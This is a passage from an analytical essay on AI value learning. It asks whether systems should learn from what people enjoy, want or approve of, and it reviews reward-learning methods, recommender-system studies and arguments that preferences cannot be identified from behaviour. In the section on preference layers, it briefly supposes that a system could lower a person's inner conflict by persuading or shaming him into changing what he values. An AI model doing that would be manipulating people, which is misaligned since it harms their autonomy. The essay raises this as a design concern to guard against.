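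The veto is harder to judge because the post never defines it exactly. Any state the man disapproves of gets a negative score, but in the unrepaired rule a disapproved state can still beat an approved one, as the example above shows. The first step also lets liking and wanting veto a state, and the repair doesn't change that. A visit to the dentist at (−8, −6, 9) scores −8, while staying at home with a bad tooth at (0, 2, −4) scores −4. An assistant using this rule would cancel an appointment that the man strongly approves of keeping.

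As for inequality, the rule ignores it wherever it takes the average. Values of (30, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) both score 10.

A good rule may still be possible, but checking one on three states shows little about how well it works. The post recommends trying out any rule in a fairly safe environment and changing it as needed. It also suggests asking people for their meta-preferences and fitting the rule to a fuller measure, such as how satisfied people are in hindsight. That measure would capture some pleasures that people disapproved of beforehand, but it is still a judgment, and the woman who regrets her biscuits might give a delicious one a low mark.

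### Reading every kind of feedback as a choice

Most researchers who combine several kinds of data instead assume that a single reward function produced all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this approach a general form. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and translate each option into something the robot could do. They assume the person chooses by the logistic rule, extended to any number of options, in which a number β multiplies the rewards and sets how reliably the person picks the best option.

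Someone comparing two recordings of a robot chooses between those recordings, while someone giving a demonstration chooses among all the ways they could have done the task. A person who can switch the robot off chooses between doing that and leaving it alone. Switching it off amounts to choosing that it stand still from then on, so the robot can infer that standing still is probably better than whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what people want, because people who didn't mind walking on it would have left marks.

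The learner can draw the right conclusion only if it knows what options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get those options wrong when nobody has listed them. The dieter ate no sugar on the evenings when he never saw any, but a learner that wrongly assumed there was a bowl of sweets in the room would take those evenings as evidence that he doesn't want sugar.

Demonstrations are also awkward because the set of things a person could have done may be infinite, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out. That paper proposes treating feedback as a ranking of behaviours instead. The choice model is still used, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

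The learner combines different kinds of feedback using Bayes's rule. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies together the probabilities of every demonstration, comparison and press of the off switch given that function. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed.

### A robot arm that learned from demonstrations and comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind called DemPref. It makes a rough estimate of the reward function from demonstrations, then refines it by showing the person pairs of possible movements, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asking which is better. Comparisons carry much less information than demonstrations, which may be clumsy, but people find them easier to get right.

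In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons with no demonstration. More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations led to worse results than one.

The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a system that learned from five demonstrations alone. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task. Many found the arm hard to steer. The robots trained only on demonstrations sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that they never reached for the target.

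This is a small study of a task in which everybody had the same instructions, so the participants had no conflict between what they wanted and what they approved of. Palan and colleagues do mention such a conflict in earlier research, where people did not want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they did. DemPref would start from the aggressive driving and use comparisons to correct it. That seems right for a car, but it assumes that the person's own driving is an inaccurate expression of a single reward, when the driver may well enjoy speed and disapprove of it.

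### One shared reward or three separate ones

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for assuming a single reward. Its system learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Baur and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that learns a separate reward function from each kind of feedback and averages them. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what a program achieves when it knows the true reward, the joint method scored 100, 100 and 95 in three small grid worlds, and the averaging method scored 94, 55 and 47. They explain that averaging mixes rewards learned on different scales. However, joint learning did worse than demonstrations alone in a spacecraft-landing game, scoring 93.5 compared with 115.7.

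The averaging method resembles the 2018 proposal, but these results are not a good test of that proposal, because all the feedback in the experiments came from a simulated person with one true reward function. Under that assumption, learning three or four functions can only add errors. The assumption does not hold for a man who wants cake but approves of fruit.

For the man in the canteen, an equal mix of everyday lunches and demonstrations led the learner to a value of 0. That result depended on using the same β for both. If the developer thinks that he chooses carelessly on ordinary days and sets β to 0.5 for those lunches and 1 for the demonstrations, the best estimate moves to about −0.75. The developer meant to describe how noisy the data were, and ended up giving approving more weight than wanting. A joint learner therefore still has a combination rule, but it sits in the settings for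 noise, where few people would look for a moral judgment. (The 2018 post suggests something similar openly, which is to weight each component by how accurately it can be measured. Accuracy seems a poor guide to importance, since a kitchen scale measures sugar better than any camera measures joy.)

Errors in these settings can greatly reduce performance. When the simulated demonstrator was noisier than the learner assumed, the joint method kept only 38% and 50% of its usual performance in two of the grid worlds. Similar errors about the other kinds of feedback reduced its performance by at most 10%. Demonstrations of everyday behaviour would also provide most of the evidence about wanting.

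Liking fits the choice model least well, because people don't choose a sincere smile from a set of options. The system that Baur and colleagues built can accept any feedback for which someone can write down a probability, so a developer could add facial expressions. But to keep liking separate from wanting and approving, the developer would have to replace the single shared reward with three and again decide how to combine them.

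### Different people with the same three values

The commenter who asked about the starting examples had another worry about the 2018 proposal. A machine must eventually combine everything it knows about a person to make decisions. A rule that does this well may have to be very complicated, and may depend on factors unrelated to the distinction between liking, wanting and approving.

For example, suppose the alcoholic's drinking and the religious gay man's relationships, from the argument between Caplan and Alexander, both have the values (5, 9, −7). Any rule that uses only those three numbers must then score them the same.

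Strength of approval has the same problem. A dieter and a devout Muslim might both rate a bacon sandwich −7. The dieter might still eat it if the rest of the breakfast was good enough, while the Muslim might be offended by the suggestion of such a trade.

Some commenters thought that three components were too few. One said that people who suffered emotional abuse as children may want to be happy but feel that they don't deserve to be. Another described a soldier who obeys an order that he doesn't like, want or approve of. The soldier is the weaker example, since he presumably wants to avoid punishment. But if someone who feels undeserving gives happiness a low approval rating, that could mean either that they think happiness is bad or that they think they don't deserve it.

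Time also complicates the rule. The post cites research suggesting that people give more weight to liking over short periods and to approving over long ones. If delay reduces the value of each component at a different rate, a developer can merge them into one ordinary reward function only by making time part of every state.

A supporter of the proposal can accept this objection and still want to measure all three components. Doctors measure blood pressure even though no formula turns it and two other readings into a treatment. The objection does defeat the hope that a short rule for combining the three numbers could largely determine what to do.

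### Values without a common scale

The 2018 proposal also assumes that a unit of liking can be worth some number of units of approving. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people's values don't always trade off like this. In their example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra hundred dollars for moving should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A single reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

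An alternative is to keep the components separate and call one state better than another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Under this rule, none of the dieter's states is better than any other. Eating the sugar scores highest on liking and wanting but lowest on approving. Never seeing the sugar scores higher than resisting it on liking and wanting, but one point lower on approving.

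The developer therefore needs a rule to break the deadlock. One option is to put approving first and use the other components only to settle ties. Under that rule the man should resist, losing 4 points of liking and 4 of wanting to gain 1 point of approving. Another option is to require approving to be at least 0 and then pick the most enjoyable remaining state, which is never seeing the sugar. This second rule is simple and gives a sensible answer here, but it would also rule out the evening of dancing for the man who is ashamed of it.

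Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in stages, in which people evaluate the options by several distinct standards, weigh those standards against one another as far as the situation allows, and then decide. The weighing can leave some options unranked. They intend the model to describe people, not to guide the design of machines, but it suggests that a learner should record which options a person left unranked, because an averaged score erases that information.

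The objection seems stronger for emigration than for dessert. People make choices about dessert every day and don't usually find the options impossible to compare. But even with dessert, a person who makes a choice has not necessarily found an exchange rate that applies to the next one.

### Preferences that change when a system acts on them

Another problem is that the components may change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences come in layers, change over time and partly form through the interactions that reveal them. For example, after a difficult choice, people often value the option they chose more than they did before, and the one they rejected less. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

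Suppose an assistant uses the dieter's behaviour to estimate how much he wants sweets, and then puts sweets where he will see them. He eats more of them, and the next estimate is higher. If the assistant had kept sweets out of the house, his craving might have faded, and the data it collected would have supported that policy just as well. Asking him to rate every state of his kitchen could also strengthen his disapproval of sugar by making him think about it.

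Kanwal and Tran's layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Their short-term layer combines wanting and pleasure, though the dopamine experiments give some reason to separate them. They argue that when layers conflict, it is unclear which should have authority. They propose limiting how much conflict between layers a system may allow to build up over time, rather than using a formula to combine the layers. One way to measure the conflict is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. For the dieter, liking and wanting both rank eating first, never seeing sugar second and resisting last. Approving reverses that order, so its conflict with each of the other two is as large as possible.

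A limit on conflict has the advantage of needing only rankings, not a common scale. But a system could reduce the dieter's conflict by persuading him to drop the diet, or by making him so ashamed of sweets that he stops enjoying them. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, and they would require that the person endorse the course of events when looking back. But the dieter would then be judging with whatever preferences the system had left him. They present their mathematics as a starting point, and the hard part will be saying how much influence is too much.

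### Treating conflict as a reason to ask

The 2018 post has a fallback that avoids most of these difficulties. The machine can treat every disagreement among the three measurements as a warning, and ask the person to confirm what he wants or help him think it through. It could hardly detect an error if it had only one measurement. A misread facial expression and a real inner conflict would both trigger a question, and the answer might show which it was.

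How well this works depends on how often the components disagree. In the invented week, 60 of the 1,000 moments fell in the mixed cells, so an assistant that asked about each one would ask 60 questions. That would be annoying but bearable if it learned from the answers. If half the moments fell in the mixed cells, it would ask 500. It would then have to ask only when the stakes were high, and it would need some rule for weighing the components to identify those cases.

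Asking also favours approving, for the same reason that typed commands do, so an assistant that always followed the dieter's replies would act much like one trained on approved examples. Its one advantage would be that it could include its other measurements in the question. If it only asks whether to buy biscuits, he will probably say no, but if it mentions that he seemed to enjoy the first one on each of the last four evenings and to get little from the rest, he might ask for a smaller packet.

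## Whether people approve of enough of what they want and enjoy

A system that learns only from examples people approve of has no record of what the dieter enjoyed. He loses little if he approves of his pleasures about as much as they are worth, but the man who is ashamed of dancing would lose a great deal. We can't tell by argument alone which man is more typical, but researchers have compared what people want, enjoy and approve of when they use phones, news and social media.

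### Phone use that people would rather cut

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use comes from self-control problems, by which they mean using more today than one would have chosen in advance. That is close to wanting something without approving of it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

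About 42% of participants wanted no change in how long they spent on their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary by the same economists.

A randomly chosen group could then set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it straight away. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

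The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted, and 12 minutes less in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped. Scrolling is therefore partly a habit, and a lapse today makes another more likely tomorrow. Once Allcott and colleagues included this effect in their model, self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

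By that estimate, people would have chosen the other 107 minutes or so in advance. The estimate is an average, though. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions and on who answered the advertisements. When the researchers reweighted the sample to better match the American population, the share of use due to self-control problems rose.

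None of this shows whether people enjoyed the minutes they did not endorse. The closest evidence comes from surveys of participants' well-being. Among those paid to cut down, an overall index rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which is small compared with how widely people's answers vary. Among those who could set limits, it rose by 0.04, which may be chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither group reported a reliable change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

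If people had been getting much pleasure from the lost minutes, their happiness might have dropped, and there is no sign that it did. This favours the view that approved examples lose little. However, a general question about happiness could easily miss twenty pleasant minutes in an evening. The result also reflects how scrolling compares with whatever people did instead, such as sleeping or watching television. This is probably the right comparison for a value learner, since an assistant that helps someone give up a pleasure they do not endorse also frees the time for something else.

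Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that social media harms its users overall, because people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. A developer could make the same mistake with approved examples. Someone who says she spends too long on Instagram disapproves of only the last half hour, and a learner that stored this as a low value for Instagram would also take away the time she approves of. The woman with the biscuits has the same problem if she can only tell the machine "no biscuits".

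### Articles people wanted and articles they ideally wanted

The phone experiment shows what people gave up, but not what a system trained on their approval would choose for them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built such a system for news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles, based on how likely people said they were to read or save the other 42.

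In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on their group, this was the article a model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one a model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, for example, and the actual model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. Participants said whether they would choose to read the article, but everyone had to read it, so its ratings don't come only from people who found it tempting.

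The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal groups for whom the two models disagreed. All ratings below are on seven-point scales.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
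| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Participants rated their enjoyment just after reading, and they enjoyed it less when the system followed their ideals. This is the most direct evidence that people lose some pleasure when a system learns from their approval. If the two groups were about the same size, the test statistics imply that enjoyment was roughly 0.26 standard deviations lower when the system followed people's ideals, while their sense of being better off was 0.37 higher.

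The gain is harder to interpret than the loss. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance will probably say afterwards that reading about it was time well spent, even if she learned nothing. Her rating may only reflect the same approval that led the system to pick the article. A better test would be whether she had saved any money a few months later. Willingness to pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in the experiment had to pay.

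Khambatta and colleagues conclude that targeting ideal preferences makes users better off, though they accept that it isn't better in every respect. Anyone who thinks enjoyment counts in its own right would say these users gained on one measure of welfare and lost on another.

The loss of enjoyment would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. Even so, the two models would have recommended the same article to half of the people in the training study. A loss of half a point of enjoyment among the other half averages to a quarter of a point across everyone.

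Recommendations based on ideals also led to more enjoyment than random ones did. Knowing what people approve of therefore helps predict what they will like, as defenders of approved examples would expect. But part of this advantage may come from people for whom both models picked the same article, since the comparison with random recommendations included them.

The training study suggests that a model can follow people's ideals while still giving them nearly as much of what they actually want. Among people for whom the models chose different articles, the ideal model's choice scored about 4 points lower out of 100 on how much they actually wanted to read it, and about 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to. This looks worthwhile, but each participant in the main experiment read only one article, and someone who is glad to have read one article on pensions may feel differently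 after reading them for a month.

### Tweets that people asked to see

On Twitter, following people's stated wishes seems to have made them feel better. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering over them. The users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

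Twitter users rated the tweets selected by the site's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

The researchers then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's stated wishes and kept the top ten. These tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's choices did. If that is right, examples these people approved of would have given them more pleasure than their behaviour did, which is the reverse of the result with news articles.

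The two results may be compatible. People enjoy reading about a paternity scandal but would rather not have wanted to, whereas an infuriating political tweet can hold their attention without giving them any pleasure. Of the emotions in political tweets, Twitter's algorithm amplified anger by far the most. A system trained on approval would remove both the scandal and the tweet, but people would miss only the scandal. How much pleasure people lose when a system learns only from approved examples would then depend on whether the things they don't endorse are mostly guilty pleasures or mostly compulsions, which could easily differ between a newspaper, a social network and a kitchen.

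The Twitter result calls for some caution. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, which Milli and colleagues only simulated in an exploratory analysis with very few tweets to choose from. Participants also reported in the same sitting how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it, so one answer may have influenced the other. And feeling happy isn't quite the same as enjoying something, since some people enjoy being angry.

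Behaviour and approval don't always conflict. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted.

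Some kinds of behaviour also matched people's values better than others. The correlation was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies among Democrats, and 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06 among Republicans. People seem to repost what they agree with and reply to what annoys them. Published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a feed could diverge from its users' values even if most of their actions matched those values. The figures for replies are rough, because only 149 people supplied the data and fewer than 7% of their actions were replies.

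A developer can therefore use some behaviour as a source of approved examples without surveying anyone. But the values in question are very general, such as tradition or caring for others. We can't tell much from a person's view of tradition about whether she approves of watching cat videos at midnight.

### Considered choices and predicted happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about larger matters than articles and tweets, including careers. They presented survey respondents with pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In one pair, the options were a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 a year with unusual hours.

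The two answers usually matched. Where they differed, people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain the choice.

Someone who answers a survey about two imaginary jobs faces no immediate temptation, so the answer probably reflects what they approve of more than what they want. If so, people's considered choices mostly match what they expect to make them happy, and differ largely for reasons a good assistant ought to respect, such as purpose and family, which would belong among the "other things" in the formula for approval. This is fairly encouraging for learning from approved examples.

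It is weaker evidence about pleasure itself. The respondents predicted their well-being and did not live through either option. They had also just said that they would choose the better-paid job, so they may have wanted to believe that it would make them happy. And a person who gives proper weight to happiness when choosing a career may still give too little weight to an evening of dancing, because people expect to have to think about careers.

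Social status stands out among the reasons. If people choose an option partly because others will respect them for it, they may approve of some things because they expect others to approve.

### Whether approval is a verdict or a performance

Socially desirable answering is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The woman might tell a researcher that she regrets all five biscuits when she privately regrets only the last two. A learner would then underestimate both how much she enjoys biscuits and how much she approves of eating them. Both sides of the debate would count this as an error, since the examples would misrepresent even what she approves of.

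A related problem arises when participants guess what a study is about and try to help. The questions that Khambatta and colleagues used in training printed ACTUALLY and IDEALLY in capitals, which probably encourages people to report a difference. The participants in the main experiment never saw those questions, but the models that chose their articles had learned from people who did.

Allcott and colleagues discuss the same danger, because other researchers have shown that people sometimes sign up for restrictions on themselves to please an experimenter or because they answer carelessly. They think this is less likely in their own study because participants kept their limits over twelve weeks rather than just agreeing to a restriction once, and those who used the limits more also reported more of the problems the limits were meant to solve. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for another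 three weeks of access to the limits.

This seems convincing, because a person who wants to impress a researcher might tick a box but is unlikely to lock herself out of Instagram every evening for three months. It also answers some of Caplan's doubts about whether many people really have conflicting wants. Most of these participants used a free, simple tool when it was on their phones, though the surveys walked them through setting it up, and the researchers suspect that fewer would have done so otherwise.

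The answers that Milli and colleagues collected are not especially virtuous either. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted removed much of the hostility towards the users' own political side but left about as much hostility towards the other side. People who were trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected both. But among committed partisans, approving of attacks on the other side may itself look good.

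The obvious way to test whether participants answered to look good is to vary who will see their answers. Neither Khambatta and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues did this, so their results can't show how much that motive contributes to the gap between what people want and what they say they want.

### Byrnes's approval reward

A person may also care about appearances when nobody is watching. The suggestion that a man takes pride in his honesty because he admires someone honest is part of a broader hypothesis by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation. Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good, and he calls one part of it "approval reward".

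Approval reward works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Each feels good when the other seems pleased and bad when the other seems upset. The brain then extends this to people who are not in the room. Byrnes thinks approval reward probably operates thousands of times a day. On his account, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read their minds. Urges, such as a craving for sweets, mostly come from the rest of the reward function.

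Byrnes applies this to saving money for a car. He argues that the saver enjoys it right away, because they are proud of the plan and tell friends about it, or at least imagine telling them, even though saving looks like an unpleasant act done for a later pleasure.

If he is right, a person's approval of their wants and pleasures itself comes from another reward and is biased towards whatever their circle admires. A learner with only approved examples would be learning mainly from that reward. The bias need not be against pleasure, since someone whose friends admire good cooks and good dancers would approve of many pleasures. The hypothesis predicts that the pleasures missing from the approved examples belong mostly to people whose friends or idols look down on those pleasures.

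The approval would still be sincere. If someone is promised that nobody will see her answers, she should perform less for others, but the promise should have little effect on approval reward, because she can imagine her friends' reaction even when she is alone. A change in whom she admires should alter her approval even if her answers were always private. Byrnes's favourite example is similar. He thinks "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money, became more common because a community grew up in which people admired it.

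Pride is also pleasant, which complicates the result with the news articles. Readers who said they felt better off after the article they ideally wanted may have been reporting real pleasure at the thought of being the sort of person who reads such things. If so, part of the gain was liking.

There is little evidence for approval reward so far, and none as strong as the experiments that separated wanting from liking. Byrnes hypothesizes that it depends on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Some readers have objected that the idea is too flexible. The pleasure of saving for a car could come from imagining the car rather than from approval, and a concept that covers both explanations is difficult to test. Another reader compared it with Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise, not just receive it. That is a friendlier reading, because a person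 who asks whether she deserves praise can decide that her friends are wrong.

Byrnes believes that approval reward is very weak in many sociopaths, which suggests a way to test this idea. They should disown fewer of their wants than other people do, and a survey of actual and ideal preferences could check this.

### Approval and poor self-knowledge

People can also misreport what they value without any social motive. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues criticise algorithms that learn only from behaviour because they learn people's "wants" and miss their "shoulds". They observe that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then watch something else. But they add that "fully replacing user behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution", because people often can't explain their own preferences. Someone may know that she prefers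 nachos without knowing what led her to prefer them.

Their objection is about explanations, but people can approve of nachos without explaining why. The objection matters more when people have to justify the examples they approve, as when GPT-4 interviewed people about their values and asked for their reasons. A salad is easier to justify than nachos, since the main reason to eat nachos is that they taste good. If people approve more readily of what they can defend, their examples will contain too little pleasure, even if they answer honestly.

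Morewedge and colleagues also describe users who value learning about the economy and the climate but feel that entertainment and sport are all they can manage after work. Such a person might put climate news on her list if asked in general, but approve of the football if asked at eight in the evening. Both answers would be her own judgment, and the second takes her tiredness into account. A developer who collects approved examples only from rested people at desks would get too serious a picture of what they approve of, and could correct much of it by asking at other times.

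Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour and other signals, such as the emotional tone of what people read. This supports measuring more than approval, but it doesn't settle whether pleasures that people disown should count. They aim to find out what people rationally prefer, and data on enjoyment could serve that aim even if approval is the final test of what counts.

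### An experiment that would measure all three

Khambatta and colleagues came closest to measuring wanting, liking and approving for the same things, but each of their participants read one article and none went back to it later. A more decisive experiment would follow people for a month through many small choices, such as what to read, eat and watch.

The researchers would measure wanting by how much effort or money a person gave up for an option at the time, liking by ratings during the activity, and approving by the person's verdict the next day and again some weeks later. They would sometimes assign the activity at random, as Khambatta and colleagues did with the articles, because otherwise they would have no data on how much the man who never goes dancing enjoys it. They would also tell half the participants that a friend would see their verdicts and promise the other half that nobody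 would.

They could then train one recommender on the approved choices alone and another on all three measurements, let each choose for new participants, and compare how much people enjoyed the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average enjoyment was 6.0 out of 10 for the recommender trained on all three measurements and 5.8 for the one trained on approved choices. The defenders of approved examples would then be right for most practical purposes. If the second figure were 4.5, they would have to argue that the extra pleasure was worth giving up.

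The private verdicts would help explain a gap of that size. If the gap nearly disappeared when people answered in private, the cause would be that people were answering to look good to others, and a developer could fix it by promising confidentiality. If the gap remained, but mainly among people whose friends disapproved of the activity, that would support Byrnes's view.

At the end of the month, the researchers could show each person a record of what they had enjoyed and ask for a final decision on what they approve of. The man who is ashamed of dancing would see that his two highest ratings came from the evenings when he danced. If he then added dancing to his approved examples, he had left it out earlier because he misjudged or misremembered how much he enjoyed it. If he agreed that the ratings were accurate and still left it out, the researchers would have found a pleasure that he does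 not endorse even with better information.

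## Whether the components can be told apart in the data

Few developers will ever run a month-long experiment that measures wanting, liking and approving separately. Most have only logs of what people did. To weigh each component appropriately, they would have to recover it from those logs, but behaviour mixes the three together. There is a mathematical argument that no amount of behavioural data is enough to separate them.

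### Planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias, and it turns the reward function into actions, which are all that a learner sees.

Different pairs can produce the same actions. Suppose a dieter takes cake whenever someone offers him cake or fruit. All of these explanations fit, with invented numbers for the rewards:

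| How he chooses | Value of cake over fruit |
|---|---|
| He always takes the better option | +3 |
| He always takes the worse option | −3 |
| He takes cake whatever it is worth | 0, or any other number |
| He takes the better option unless something sweet is within reach | −3 |

Observing more lunches would not help, because every row predicts cake at all of them. The ambiguity remains even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward function, as in the third row. A machine can't find a safe compromise either, because whatever it does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

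### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both.

Running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The pair in the third row, with a reward of 0, needs a program barely longer than that, so the explanation that the dieter values nothing and just does what he does is about as simple as an explanation can get. Another very simple pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else, and has him always choose the option with the highest reward.

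An explanation that most people would find sensible is longer, because its planner has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, with reasons but no proof.

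Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be nearly as simple. A programmer could produce it by adding only a few characters, which reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given. The same change turns the first row of the table into the second.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. It does, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

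### Wanting cake on balance, or giving in

Nobody believes the second row, but to reject it, a learner has to assume that people more or less pursue what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because a learner can't get them from observing behaviour. They point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so people must share many of these assumptions. They hope that a few of them will be enough for a machine.

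Ruling out the absurd explanations leaves the first and fourth rows. The dieter may want cake on balance and talk about his diet because it sounds good, or he may be giving in to temptation. Caplan and Alexander disagreed about the alcoholic in much the same way. Caplan in effect puts the craving into the reward function, while Alexander treats it as a fault in the planner. Assuming that people are roughly rational can't settle which explanation is right, because the dieter is roughly rational under both.

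Other behaviour might help. If he takes the long way round the canteen to avoid the dessert counter, it looks more likely that he gives in when he sees cake. Someone who favours the first row could reply that he enjoys the walk, or that he values cake only once he has seen it. These replies make the reward function more complicated, so simplicity gives some reason to reject them. Simplicity is useful here only because somebody has already rejected the empty explanation and the upside-down one.

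### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes temptation in its model of how people plan. It keeps the logistic choice rule but allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the person's impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (which counts as $3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they will change their mind and take the $100.

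In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if all she wanted was a doughnut. A better explanation is that she meant to reach the café and did not foresee that she would give in. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

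The learner infers Alice's preferences from the routes she takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, that k is 1, and that the nearer doughnut shop is 7 minutes from her starting point, the second is 8 minutes away and the café is 10. If the café were worth less than about 8.3 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If it were worth more than 18, she would have walked past the second shop, because the café two minutes further on would have outweighed the doughnut in front of her. Leaving chance aside, the café's value must lie between these two figures. Evans and colleagues' program similarly inferred that either Alice chooses very randomly, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not too much more.

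False beliefs could also explain these routes. Alice may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. Beth's long route goes towards a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the person on the map knew all the facts and had gone to the café twice before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference more often than temptation, and the program's three most plausible explanations for each route matched theirs.

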